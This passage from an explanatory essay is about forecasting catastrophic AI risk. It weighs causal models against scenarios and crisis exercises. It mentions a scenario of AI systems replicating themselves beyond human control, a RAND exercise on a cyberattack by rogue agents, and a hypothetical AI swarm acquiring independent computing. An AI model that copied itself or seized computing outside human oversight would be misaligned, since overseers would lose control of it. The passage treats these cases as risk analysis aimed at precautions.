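Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that causal models can produce reliable forecasts of human extinction from AI. They contrast AI with asteroids, where scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur and how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the main unknowns concern technology and government, and no established theory connects them to a probability. Forecasters also can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong.

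That criticism applies more to the swarm's goals and its ability to adapt than to the number of machines with a particular flaw or the time needed to patch them. The forecaster can take those quantities from past cases and use the causal model to connect them, much as the US offshore regulator now multiplies a flow rate by the time needed to drill a relief well.

Written scenarios and crisis exercises are looser versions of the same approach. The Rogue Replication Timeline, for example, is a scenario about AI systems that copy themselves beyond human control, and the research organization RAND has run an exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Scenarios and exercises can help forecasters notice something they left out, such as who has the authority to disconnect a cloud provider. But someone chose the events in advance, so a vivid or detailed story isn't evidence that those events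 are likely.

Causal models are especially useful for estimating what a precaution would achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not a "fixed, random probability of disaster". If stricter checks by cloud companies cut the swarm's chance of obtaining independent computing from 30 to 10 percent, the chance of completing all the steps in the example would fall from 2.4 to 0.8 percent, and the average loss would fall by almost $5 billion. A list of past worms can't show the effect of these checks, because none of those worms needed a powerful AI model to run.
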